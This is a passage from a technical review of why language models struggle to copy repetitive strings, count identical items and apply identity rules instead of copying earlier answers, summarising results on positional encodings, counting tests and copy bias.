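| RoPE | No | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| Value rotations | No | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

All five standard designs did badly on identical strings, even at lengths within the training range, so the kind of rounding in the proof is probably not the whole explanation. ALiBi and RoPE did much better on block strings. Changes of letter may have made it easier to track position in the string, and the training data contained eight times as many block strings as identical ones.

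### Positions in rows and columns

Wen and colleagues propose 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column instead of a single position. A line break ends a row, and the next token starts a new one at column 0. With the source and the copy on separate lines, a half-finished copy of "b a b a a" looks like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | b | a | b | a | a | line break |
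| Row 1 | Output | : | b | a | | | | |

The model has just written the "a" in column 3. The next letter to copy is one row up and one column to the right, as it is at every step and for any source length. After the last letter, that cell contains the line break, so the model can learn to stop there. With ordinary positions, the next letter in this prompt is L + 2 tokens back, where L is the length of the source.

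In each attention head, half of each query and key vector rotates with the token's row and the other half with its column, so the comparison between two tokens reflects the differences in their rows and columns.

With 2D-RoPE, one layer is enough to copy binary strings, whereas a one-layer transformer with ordinary RoPE cannot copy every string of up to five tokens. In the proof, every token has the same query and key, so attention depends only on position and repetition makes no difference. The theorem covers only the choice between 0 and 1, not when the model stops.

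A second theorem states that the weights with the lowest training loss also copy strings far longer than those in training. But it assumes vectors with more than 10,000 components and a training length greater than the fourth power of that number. That is over 10¹⁶ tokens, far more than the training length of any real model.

Wen and colleagues trained one-layer models on strings of up to 100 tokens, and those with 2D-RoPE perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length. Twelve-layer models copied perfectly at up to 100 times the training length. Their context window had room for strings of only about 13,000 tokens, so they could not have been tested on much longer strings.

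The team also trained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary web text. They then trained each model to copy imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens and tested it on longer ones. A hybrid version alternated RoPE and 2D-RoPE layers. The last column gives the average score on eight general benchmarks, which mostly test common-sense reasoning.

| Parameters | Web text, in tokens | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | General score |
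|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 7B | RoPE | 97.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.4 |
| 350M | 7B | Hybrid | 99.6% | 57.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.2 |
| 350M | 7B | 2D-RoPE | 97.4% | 69.2% | 33.4% | 2.4% | 40.4 |
| 730M | 15B | RoPE | 97.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.0 |
| 730M | 15B | Hybrid | 95.4% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.5 |
| 730M | 15B | 2D-RoPE | 99.4% | 74.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 45.2 |
| 1.4B | 28B | RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.9 |
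| 1.4B | 28B | Hybrid | 100.0% | 73.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 47.2 |
| 1.4B | 28B | 2D-RoPE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% | 46.8 |
| 730M | 100B | RoPE | 99.6% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.0 |
| 730M | 100B | Hybrid | 99.2% | 52.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.2 |
| 730M | 100B | 2D-RoPE | 100.0% | 96.3% | 72.8% | 15.8% | 46.2 |

At the longest training length, the RoPE models copied at least 97% of the imbalanced strings, so they had learned to handle this kind of repetition. The advantage of 2D-RoPE appears only on longer strings. Using 2D-RoPE does little harm to general ability, since scores within each group differ by at most 1.5 points.

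Recursive strings, which were not in the copy training, would be a better test of whether the models had learned to copy in general, but the published results for them contradict each other. The 1.4-billion-parameter model with 2D-RoPE scores 87.3% at 8K in the main results and 1.8% in the appendix, although its scores on imbalanced strings and the general benchmarks are identical in both. In both sets of results, the RoPE models copied fewer than 25% of recursive strings at 1K, the length at which they copied nearly all the imbalanced ones.

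On the Python list task, the 350-million-parameter model with 2D-RoPE was trained on lists of 50 to 150 values and converted lists up to three times as long without a mistake. Wen and colleagues also report that their models beat the commercial ones on the binary and list tasks, but their models had the advantage of having been trained on those tasks. The table's comparison between RoPE and 2D-RoPE is fairer because both models had the same training.

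2D-RoPE depends on line breaks. When an asterisk separated the source from the copy instead, it lost most of its advantage. A further version, Auto-2D-RoPE, learns where to start new rows. At each token it calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, u and v, and updates the position:

new column = u × column + v

new row = row + 1 − u

The next token is one column to the right in the same row if u and v are both 1, and starts a new row if both are 0. This version could still copy strings longer than those in training when an asterisk replaced the line break, but using it in large language models remains future work.

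A source with several lines, such as computer code, would bring back part of the original problem. Each token and its copy would still be in matching columns, but the number of rows between them would depend on how many lines the source had.

### Rotating the values

The design by Guo and colleagues keeps a single position for each token. Its heads rotate the value vectors to record the remainder when a token's distance from the last boundary token is divided by the head's period. A head with a period of 5 rotates a vector by 72 degrees per token, so a distance of 17 tokens gives three full turns plus 144 degrees, the same direction as a distance of 2 tokens.

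The second layer uses these remainders to find the next letter. In the theoretical design, a candidate token that is d places away from the correct one gets the score

[cos(2πd/5) − 1] + [cos(2πd/7) − 1] + [cos(2πd/11) − 1] + [cos(2πd/13) − 1]

when the periods are 5, 7, 11 and 13. The correct token scores 0, and any mismatch in a remainder lowers the score:

| Places from the correct token | Period 5 | Period 7 | Period 11 | Period 13 | Total |
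|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.96 | −1.75 | −4.93 |
| 1,925 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 5,005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some distant tokens score almost as well as the correct one, so the network has to multiply the scores by a large number before the softmax. The scores are equal at 5,005 places, so multiplying them does not help there.

In a source of 5,008 letters, letters 1 and 5,006 have the same four remainders, as do letters 2 and 5,007 and letters 3 and 5,008. If the letters in a pair differ, the remainders alone cannot identify both letters correctly. In a random string, the letters in each pair match with a probability of only 1 in 26, so almost every copy should contain a mistake.

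This fits the trained networks' sharp drop in accuracy just past 5,005 letters. At 5,000 letters, the three networks copied 97%, 89% and 100% of random strings. At 5,008, they copied an average of 0.35% of random strings and 25% of block strings. Only about 4% of block strings should begin and end with the same letter, so the networks probably used other information besides the remainders, perhaps the letter they had just written.

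When every letter in a string is the same, a network can confuse two letter positions and still output the right letter. It makes a mistake only if it confuses a letter with the end-of-input token. At 5,008 letters, the three networks copied 73%, 91% and 3% of these strings.

Adding periods extends the range quickly. The product of the eight primes from 2 to 19 is about 9.7 million, so eight heads could distinguish that many distances. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any large enough maximum length, a two-layer network of this kind can copy every string up to that length and stop correctly.

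The six-layer models in the earlier table differed from this design in size and training, so the two-layer control is a closer comparison. It had the same periods and training data but rotated the queries and keys instead of the values. It copied none of the 2,000-letter strings, while the value-rotation networks copied all of them. The control had also trained for longer, with 195,000 updates against at most 158,200.

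These networks only copied letters. A language model also uses values to pass on the meaning of words, and rotating the values might interfere with that. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested whether it does, or tried combining value rotations with RoPE.

### The cause in commercial models

At a fixed length of 1,000 tokens, repetition makes copying harder for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. Wen and colleagues conjecture that commercial models mix content matching with unreliable position tracking, and that their positional encodings favour this mixture. This would explain why the models do worse on both repetitive and long strings.

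The evidence for this mechanism comes from small models. In one of them, attention to the boundary tokens became patchy on a string longer than those in training, and it broke down once the copy passed the training length. Changing only the positional encoding also made a large difference in language models. But both teams tested the commercial models through the providers' servers and did not examine their attention.

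In theory, two layers are enough for a RoPE model to copy correctly. Models may fail because training rarely finds such a solution. Wen and colleagues say there is still no full theoretical explanation of why deeper RoPE models fail.

The mechanism also doesn't explain some failures, such as Qwen3.5's empty replies to repetitive sources. A model that had lost its place in a run of b's would still write the first b. Companies train chat models to avoid endless repetition, which might make a model end its reply immediately when it should write hundreds of identical letters. Neither study tested this, but researchers could compare the probability an open model gives the end marker at the first step before and after chat training.

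## Counting identical items

When a model copies a row of a's, each letter it writes matches one letter in the source. The count can't be read from any single letter because it depends on all of them, so removing any one of 137 a's changes the correct answer to 136.

Counting identical items differs from looking up a number in a phone book, where the model can find the answer in one place and ignore the other entries. It also differs from adding up a list of bills, where someone who stops halfway can write down the subtotal after the electricity bill and find the place again. With identical items, a note reading "70 so far" doesn't help to find the 71st "a".

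Attention is also poorly suited to counting, because it returns an average, and 50 identical vectors have the same average as 51.

### The counting test

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tests how far 205 models can count. Each model receives a system prompt to count exactly and return only an integer, and a request for the number of times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a".

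The test starts with one item and adds one more for each new request. A program marks a reply correct only if its last integer is the exact total, so a reply without a number is wrong. The models had no tools and could use up to 8,192 tokens per reply, including any reasoning. The requests set the temperature to 0, but 33 of the models reject or ignore this setting.

The result is a record of right and wrong replies. Dai and Fan define counting capacity as the length that best divides this record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. Suppose c₁ of the first k replies are right, and c₂ of the remaining n − k. The accuracies on the two sides are p₁ = c₁/k, which must be above one half, and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), which must be below it. With these accuracies, the probability of the observed record is

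p₁^c₁ · (1 − p₁)^(k − c₁) · p₂^c₂ · (1 − p₂)^(n − k − c₂)

and the capacity is the k that makes this probability highest.

Suppose a model gives these replies to rows of one to ten items:

| Length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The first mistake comes at three items, but a cut just before it explains the record poorly, because the model then gets the next three lengths right:

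| Cut after | Right up to the cut | Right after the cut | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 2 of 2 | 3 of 8 | 0.5% |
| 5 items | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.7% |
| 6 items | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6.7% |
| 7 items | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 1.5% |

The capacity is therefore 6. To avoid finding a limit where there is none, the method also compares the best cut with a single accuracy for the whole record. Here a single accuracy of 50% gives the record a probability of 0.1%. The best cut makes the record about 69 times as probable, which is enough because the method requires a ratio greater than the number of replies, 10.

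Testing continues until the 95% confidence interval for accuracy beyond the cut lies entirely below 50%. Four wrong replies out of four are just enough, so this test would end at ten items.

Early slips like the one at three items are common. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave a correct answer at some length beyond its first mistake. There are more measurements than models because many models could run both with and without reasoning.

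### How far models count

Every model whose test gave a clear result eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 445 | 404 |
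| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72 | 72 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Newer models do not always count higher, as the Claude Opus models show. Dai and Fan point out that the median capacity rose only 1.6-fold, from 35 to 56, between models released in 2023 and 2026, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. But the 2023 figure comes from four models. Between 2024 and 2026, the median capacity doubled from 27 to 56, and the median window grew about eightfold.

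Larger models tended to count further. Across the 103 models with a published size, the rank correlation between capacity and total parameters was 0.69. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and the size of that part predicted capacity much less well.

Models' counting accuracy drops abruptly beyond a certain number of items. Claude Fable 5 got at least 80% of answers right at 313 items, but no more than 20% at 345. These figures come from five repeated tests and are smoothed over neighbouring lengths. In the nine models tested this way, the drop from 80% to 20% typically spanned a range of lengths equal to about one tenth of the model's capacity.

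Repeated tests of the same model usually gave similar capacities, but a single result could differ from the others by 20% to 30%. If one model scores 50 items and another scores 60, that is therefore not good evidence that the second counts better.

### Errors of a hundred and round guesses

Some wrong answers are off by a round number. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The model might have counted correctly but written the number wrong, so Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words instead. With words, 31 of 62 errors were still exactly 100 too low.

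When asked for only the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, on rows of up to 479 items. Its count seems to have been 100 too low, with the units digit still correct. This model reasons before it answers, so the mistake may have happened in the reasoning.

Other wrong answers cluster at certain round numbers, whatever the true count. Barbero, Banino and colleagues saw this earlier in Gemini 1.5, whose most common answer in their counting tasks was 100 (*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, 2024). They suggest that the model was estimating the size of the row instead of counting the items.

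### Changing the symbol or the separator

The number of items a model can count can depend on the symbols used, which suggests that the model is not counting items in the abstract. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's when they were separated by commas, but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Llama 4 Maverick counted 55 items when each was "a", but only 5 when each was "aa".

Dai and Fan tested 16 models with eleven combinations of symbol and separator. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity (95% confidence interval, 50% to 88%), and differences between combinations accounted for 6%. The remaining 18% came from combinations that suited some models better than others and from random variation between tests.

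The 77% figure depends on which models were tested, because their median capacities ranged from 12 to 295. Among six open models with more similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39% of the variance and differences between encodings for 30%. The choice of symbol therefore matters little when comparing a very good counter with a very bad one, but it can easily change the ranking of two similar models.

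### Why reasoning often doesn't help

For 77 models, Dai and Fan could compare the same model with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Seven models gained over half their original capacity, and two lost more than a third.

In 16 of the pairs, the model with reasoning ran out of tokens before it clearly lost count, so its true capacity may have been higher. Repeating these tests with four times the token limit raised the median change across all 77 pairs from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still had no clear counting limit.

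Reasoning traces show several ways that models miscount. A model can number the items as "1. a, 2. a", but it then has to stop at the right number, which is also the hard part of copying a repetitive string. Among 697 traces that led to wrong answers, the model counted past the end of the row in 96 and stopped at a round number in 125. In another 140, it kept checking its count until it ran out of tokens. In 434 of the traces, the visible reasoning did not account for the final number, but some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, so the calculation may be missing.

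Claude Sonnet 5 could count only 89 identical items with reasoning on, but it could follow a chain of 299 links of the form "this word points to that word" and apply 320 additions and subtractions in a row to a starting number. Length alone therefore does not explain the counting limit. In the two longer tasks, each step has its own text, which the model can find again.

Dai and Fan found no prompt that raised capacity, but apart from turning reasoning on, they tested only long stretches of neutral text before the question, on a single service. Instructing the model to copy the row with a number beside each item would be a more informative test.

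### Copying the same row

To check whether the difficulty lies in counting itself, Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the row into a tool call. The program then compared the number of items in the copy with the number in the source.

| Model | Counting capacity | Copying limit | Errors beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 420 | 50 to 200 items missing |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 448 | up to 475 items too many |

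Both models could copy rows that they could not count. Claude Sonnet 5's copying limit was five times its counting capacity, so it must have had some way of stopping at the right place without being able to report the total, perhaps by tracking its position in the source. This also makes its counting capacity with reasoning harder to explain, since numbering the items as it copied them would have given it the answer for rows of up to 448 items.

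Copying still failed at a few hundred items, far fewer than either model's context window can hold. The errors resemble the overlong and shortened copies that Guo and colleagues got from Qwen3.5. The experiment cannot show whether the models misread the source, lost their place or failed to stop. Dai and Fan suggest that software agents pass a reference to the stored data instead of having the model write the data out again.

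### The count inside the model

A model may represent the count internally and still give the wrong answer. Researchers can look for the count with a linear probe, a formula that estimates it from a weighted sum of the model's internal values. They fit the weights on sequences of some lengths and test the formula on sequences of other lengths.

Dai and Fan found that estimates from such probes closely followed the count in six open models for rows within the model's capacity. For longer rows, the estimate from an early layer still rose with row length, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell. Some information about row length therefore remained in the early layers but no longer led to an exact answer.

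A probe can find information that the model does not use. Changing the probe's estimate at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect on the answers. But in three of the models, shifting the count at the item positions in the middle layers moved the answer in the same direction.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the internal states of a row's last eight to twelve items with those from a different row, then added more items and asked for the total. If the original row has 20 items, the other row has 30 and 5 more are added, a model that continues from the transplanted count should answer 35 instead of 25. The three models tested gave exactly the predicted total in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases. These states can therefore carry a running count, though not reliably in every model.

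Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, studied much shorter rows. Asked to count ten repetitions of "apple", Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Probes could recover the correct count almost perfectly, but a component late in the network wrote the wrong number, and disabling that component changed the answer.

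Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly and then overwrite it. The probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a longer row also makes the prompt longer, so a probe that detected only prompt length would do just as well. Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing the counted symbol with others, and their probes could still estimate both. But the models answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time on these mixed rows, even though the counts were far below the models' capacities for identical items.

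### What long runs do to attention

Barbero and colleagues attribute counting errors to lost information. They compare a sequence with the same sequence after its last token is repeated once more. They prove that if the effect of position fades with distance, the final internal states for the two sequences become more similar as the sequence grows. Rounding can eventually make these states identical, as in the proof about copying long runs, and the model must then give the same answer for both sequences. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the states was close to the limit of numerical precision at around 50 repeated digits.

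They found that putting a comma after every third digit kept the internal states further apart. Separators also helped in Dai and Fan's tests, where replacing the comma and space between a's with only a space lowered the capacity of 15 of the 16 models. But separators are not always enough, as the poor results with the section sign show. Long runs of one token cannot fully explain the difficulty, since mixed rows were harder to count than identical items.

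Long runs can also disrupt how a model treats the start of a text. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, called an attention sink. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens in Llama 2. The first attention layer marks the opening token, and a few neurons in a later layer greatly increase the marked token's internal values. The layers after that then attend to it strongly.

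The first layer detects the opening token partly because no different token comes before it. After hundreds of repetitions of a word such as "cat", the text before them has little influence on the average, so the layer's output is almost the same as for a single "cat" with nothing before it. The model then treats the repeated tokens as if they were also at the start of the text, and may begin to write unrelated text. When Yona and colleagues disabled the neurons responsible, the unusually large values shrank.

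Venkatesh found no sign that attention collapsed in this way on rows of ten words. The two findings are compatible, because the effect in Llama 2 grows with the number of repetitions. The effect may contribute to errors on long rows but is unlikely to explain why a model miscounts ten apples.

### Writing a word a set number of times

A request to write "school" seven times reverses the counting task, since the model receives the number and has to produce the items. *MLissard* (2024) includes requests of this kind, with totals of up to 33 repetitions. Exact scoring is simple, but some tests give partial credit. In *MaXIFE* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions, an answer that contains the phrase at least once scores

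max(0, 1 − 0.2D²)

where D is the difference between the requested and actual number of repetitions. An answer with one repetition too many scores 0.8, and one with two too many scores 0.2. The penalty is the same whether the request was for 3 repetitions or 100.

Written numbers help more when a model has to produce a set number of items than when it counts an existing row. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write a countdown marker with each word, so it only needs to subtract one from the last number it wrote. Because the model creates each item together with its number, it never has to match the number to an item in the prompt.

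Text-to-speech models have a related problem when the text already contains the repetitions. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models sentences such as "The dog was very very very big", with up to 32 copies of the repeated word. For comparison, they replaced the copies with the same number of words drawn from a set of eight, with no word appearing twice in a row.

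With six or more words in that place, the models spoke the right number of words 94.3% of the time for the varied sentences and 18.2% for the repetitive ones. The sentences had the same number of words, so length cannot explain the gap. In the four models tested, repeating a pattern of two words instead of one raised the success rate from 10.4% to 47.9%, and a pattern of eight words raised it to 93.1%.

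VITS, an older program that assigns a duration to each piece of the text, did slightly better on the repetitive sentences than on the varied ones. F5-TTS, which plans only the total duration, did much worse on the repetitive ones. Giving it the correct total did not help with 12 or more repetitions. This suggests that keeping a separate place for each item matters more than knowing the overall length.

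### Counting and long tasks

Dai and Fan are interested in counting because a long project can also depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, a researcher's conclusion may rest on dozens of results, including failed experiments, and not appear in any single one. Dai and Fan call the ability to maintain a summary of everything so far "task modeling", and suggest that counting is its simplest case.

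If so, models that count further should also complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon from how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Better models tend to do well on most tests, so Dai and Fan also calculated how much of each correlation remained after controlling for general capability, which they measured with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.

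| Test | Correlation with counting capacity | After controlling for general capability |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 0.78 (27 models) | 0.74 (24 models) |
| WeirdML | 0.80 (49 models) | 0.30 (43 models) |
| Balrog | 0.87 (16 models) | 0.07 (13 models) |

The METR result remained statistically significant after a correction for searching through 66 benchmarks. Still, it is unclear whether counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon. Adding it to the general index improved predictions by an estimated 6 percentage points of explained variance, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −24 to 30.

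Comparisons of individual models also show that counting further does not guarantee a longer time horizon. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600. GPT-5.2 had a counting capacity of only 152, but its time horizon was 352 minutes, over three times that of Opus 4.

Dai and Fan also tested whether models could track four objects through a series of swaps. With reasoning off, the correlation between tracking and counting capacity was 0.66 across 22 models, but it fell to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models. Across 13 models, reasoning increased the number of swaps they could track by a median of 4.6-fold, while their median counting capacity rose by only 7%. The swaps are written in the prompt, so a model can go back and work through them one by one.

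If counting and other work use the same limited ability, doing both at once should reduce counting capacity. In single tests, applying a rule to a row of digits appeared to reduce it by 36% in one model and 28% in another, but this effect disappeared when the researchers ran five tests of each. Following a chain of words reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by about a third in all five tests, but had no clear effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

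Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. Agents can keep written notes, so it is not obvious why they would need to hold a total internally. An agent may have to take in all its notes at once before each step, which would limit how many it can use. Researchers could test this by varying the length of the notes while keeping the task the same.

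## Copying compared with applying a rule

A model can give a correct answer by applying a rule or by repeating an answer already in the prompt. Suppose the task is to give the last letter of a word, and the prompt contains the examples "table: e" and "green: n", followed by "stone:". The correct answer is e, which a model could get by finding the last letter of "stone" or by repeating the answer for "table". Replacing "stone" with "chair" would distinguish the two methods, because the correct answer would then be r, which is not among the earlier answers.

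### Identity rules

An identity rule depends only on which items in a sequence are the same. In the pattern ABA, the third item repeats the first, as in "ga ti ga". In ABB, it repeats the second, as in "ga ti ti".

Gary Marcus and three colleagues made these patterns well known with an experiment published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants heard one of the patterns for two minutes, then heard both patterns with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first version, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. Since every test syllable was new, the infants could not have relied on which syllable usually follows which. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can learn a rule such as "the third item is the same as the first". A simple recurrent network failed the same test.

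The result for infants is now in doubt. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the experiment run in 30 laboratories. The main analysis, of 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months, gave strong evidence of no effect. The test is still useful for computer models because it measures whether a learner can extend "same as before" to symbols it has never seen.

### Why some algorithms cannot extend the rule

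Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, imagine a language in which every word has two letters. AA, CC and EE are valid words, while GA, EH and RA are not. Most people would presumably accept YY as a new word and reject YZ. But some algorithms must give YY and YZ the same score if no word in the training data ended in Y or Z. The proof is short:

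1. Let σ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in second place and changes nothing else. It turns YY into YZ.
2. No training word ends in Y or Z, so σ leaves the training data D unchanged, and σ(D) = D.
3. Let S(D, w) be the score that the algorithm gives a word w after training on D. Assume that swapping Y and Z in second place, in both the training data and the test word, does not change the score, so S(σ(D), σ(w)) = S(D, w).
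4. Then S(D, YY) = S(σ(D), σ(YY)) = S(D, YZ).

The argument depends on the assumption in step 3. The assumption holds, on average over random starting points, for an ordinary network with a separate input for each letter in each place. Y in first place and Y in second place are then unrelated inputs, and nothing in the training data connects them. The assumption fails for an algorithm that compares the two letters directly, because swapping letters in only one place changes whether they match.

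Tupper and Shahriari trained networks of this kind on the 24 words from AA to XX and on 48 words with two different letters. The networks gave AA a score near 1. They gave YY and ZZ scores of about 0.3, statistically indistinguishable from their scores for YZ and ZY. Adding more layers did not help.

Neural networks can fail to apply a rule to new sequences even when they have seen all the letters in training. In *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, Weyde and Kopparti (2018) trained several standard networks, including LSTMs, to tell ABA from ABB. The networks learned the training sequences perfectly but did no better than guessing on new letters. When they had to predict the third letter, they got 0% right, mostly because they only predicted letters from the training data. They also did no better than guessing when the test used the training letters in new sequences. They succeeded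 once Weyde and Kopparti added units that compare one letter with another.

Another remedy is to use the same weights in several places. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers. They trained the networks only on even numbers, which end in 0, and tested them only on odd numbers, which end in 1. A standard network copied 12% of the odd numbers correctly. A network that used the same weights for every digit copied all of them, because what it had learned about a 1 in other positions also applied to the last position. Networks with a different kind of weight sharing could extend the ABA and ABB patterns to new words.

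Neural networks can therefore extend identity rules to new symbols, but in these experiments the researchers built in the necessary comparison or sharing rather than having the networks learn it.

### Identity rules in a prompt

A transformer uses the same weights at every position and compares tokens through attention, so the assumption in Tupper and Shahriari's proof does not describe it well. Giving the pattern in a prompt also changes the task, because the model has to work out the rule from a few examples while its parameters stay fixed. The test tokens do not appear in those examples, but they did appear in the training data, so success on them is weaker evidence that the model applies a rule than success on symbols absent from training.

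In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of random tokens. With words as tokens, a prompt might be "sun pen sun, dog hat dog, cup fox", and the answer would be "cup". The model got 95% right. A simple induction head cannot produce this answer, because the last word, "fox", has not occurred before.

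The researchers found attention heads that carry out three steps:

1. In early layers, heads at the third word of each example find the earlier word that matches it and record that word's place. For "sun pen sun", they record that the third word matches the first.
2. In middle layers, heads at the end of the prompt look back at these records and predict that the next word will also match the first word of its example.
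3. In later layers, heads fetch the first word of the unfinished example, "cup".

To test the first step, the team compared prompts such as "sun pen sun" and "pen sun sun". The third word is "sun" in both, but it matches the first word in one and the second word in the other. When the team transferred the early heads' outputs from one prompt to the other, the model's answer moved towards the pattern of the prompt the outputs came from. Since the third word was the same in both prompts, the outputs must have contained information about its role in the pattern.

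The last step is still copying, since "cup" is in the prompt, but the rule determines which word to copy. A model that always repeated one of the two words in the unfinished example would be right about half the time, so 95% accuracy is good evidence that Llama3-70B used the earlier examples.

A test like this needs tokens whose identities do not indicate which rule applies. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) takes the same precaution when training models on these patterns. Every prompt uses four newly drawn tokens, and ABA and ABB are equally likely.

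### Copy bias

Models sometimes repeat an earlier answer from the prompt when the rule gives a different one. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) calls this copy bias. In one example, the prompt gives the number of vowels in "New York" as 2 and in "Lyon" as 1, then asks about "Florida". The correct answer is 3, and an answer of 1 or 2 counts as a copying error.

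The researchers examined three small models, GPT2-Small, Bloom-560M and OPT-1.3B, on tasks such as turning singular nouns into plurals. Most errors were copies of earlier answers. They then used the vowel task to find neurons that promoted copying, and removed between 1% and 10% of the neurons in one layer. Removing them also improved results on other tasks, which suggests that some of the same neurons promote copying across tasks.

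The definition of a copying error identifies copying more reliably in some tasks than in others. If a model gives "houses" as the plural of "mouse" and "houses" was an earlier answer, the model probably copied it. But a wrong vowel count is often a small number that appears in the examples by chance. In a task with only two possible labels, both shown in the prompt, every wrong label counts as a copying error. The definition also excludes any copied answer that happens to be correct.

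### When the nearest example contradicts the rule

A conflict test avoids these problems by making copying and the rule predict two specific, different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, used invented words with endings that depend on a description. Here is one of their examples:

| Word | Description | Form |
|---|---|---|
| pab | many | pab-nak |
| trum | big | trum-or |
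| fen | one | fen-um |
| dap | small | dap-il |
| zud | big, one | zud-or-um |
| vok | small, many | vok-il-nak |
| gib | small, one | gib-il-um |
| wug | big, many | ? |

The ending for "big" is "or" and the ending for "many" is "nak", so the correct form is "wug-or-nak". No other word in the prompt has this combination. The nearest example is "zud", which is also big. A model that copies the endings of "zud" would write "wug-or-um". In the actual tests, the prompt gives two examples of each description in random order, and the words, endings and missing combination change every time.

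The main measure compares the probabilities of the copied form and the correct one:

P(copy) = p(copied) / [p(copied) + p(correct)]

The team also checked how often the correct form was the most probable of the four possible combinations, where guessing would give 25%, and how often the model wrote it without being shown any options. These are the results for all 17 models, on 320 prompts each:

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written |
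|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 91% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86% | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75% | 5% | 1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 73% | 12% | 5% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49% | 17% | 4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 16% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10% | 83% | 57% |
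| Gemma-3 4B | 9% | 84% | 54% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1% | 99% | 80% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Six models clearly preferred the copied form, eight preferred the correct one, and three were undecided. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Pythia 12B preferred the copied form and Qwen3 1.7B did not. All of these models are small by current standards, so the proportions are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

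P(copy) compares only two candidates, so a model can have a high P(copy) and still usually write something other than the copied form. Qwen2.5 0.5B had a P(copy) of 86% but wrote the copied form for only 7% of prompts. For 75% of prompts, it stopped after one ending.

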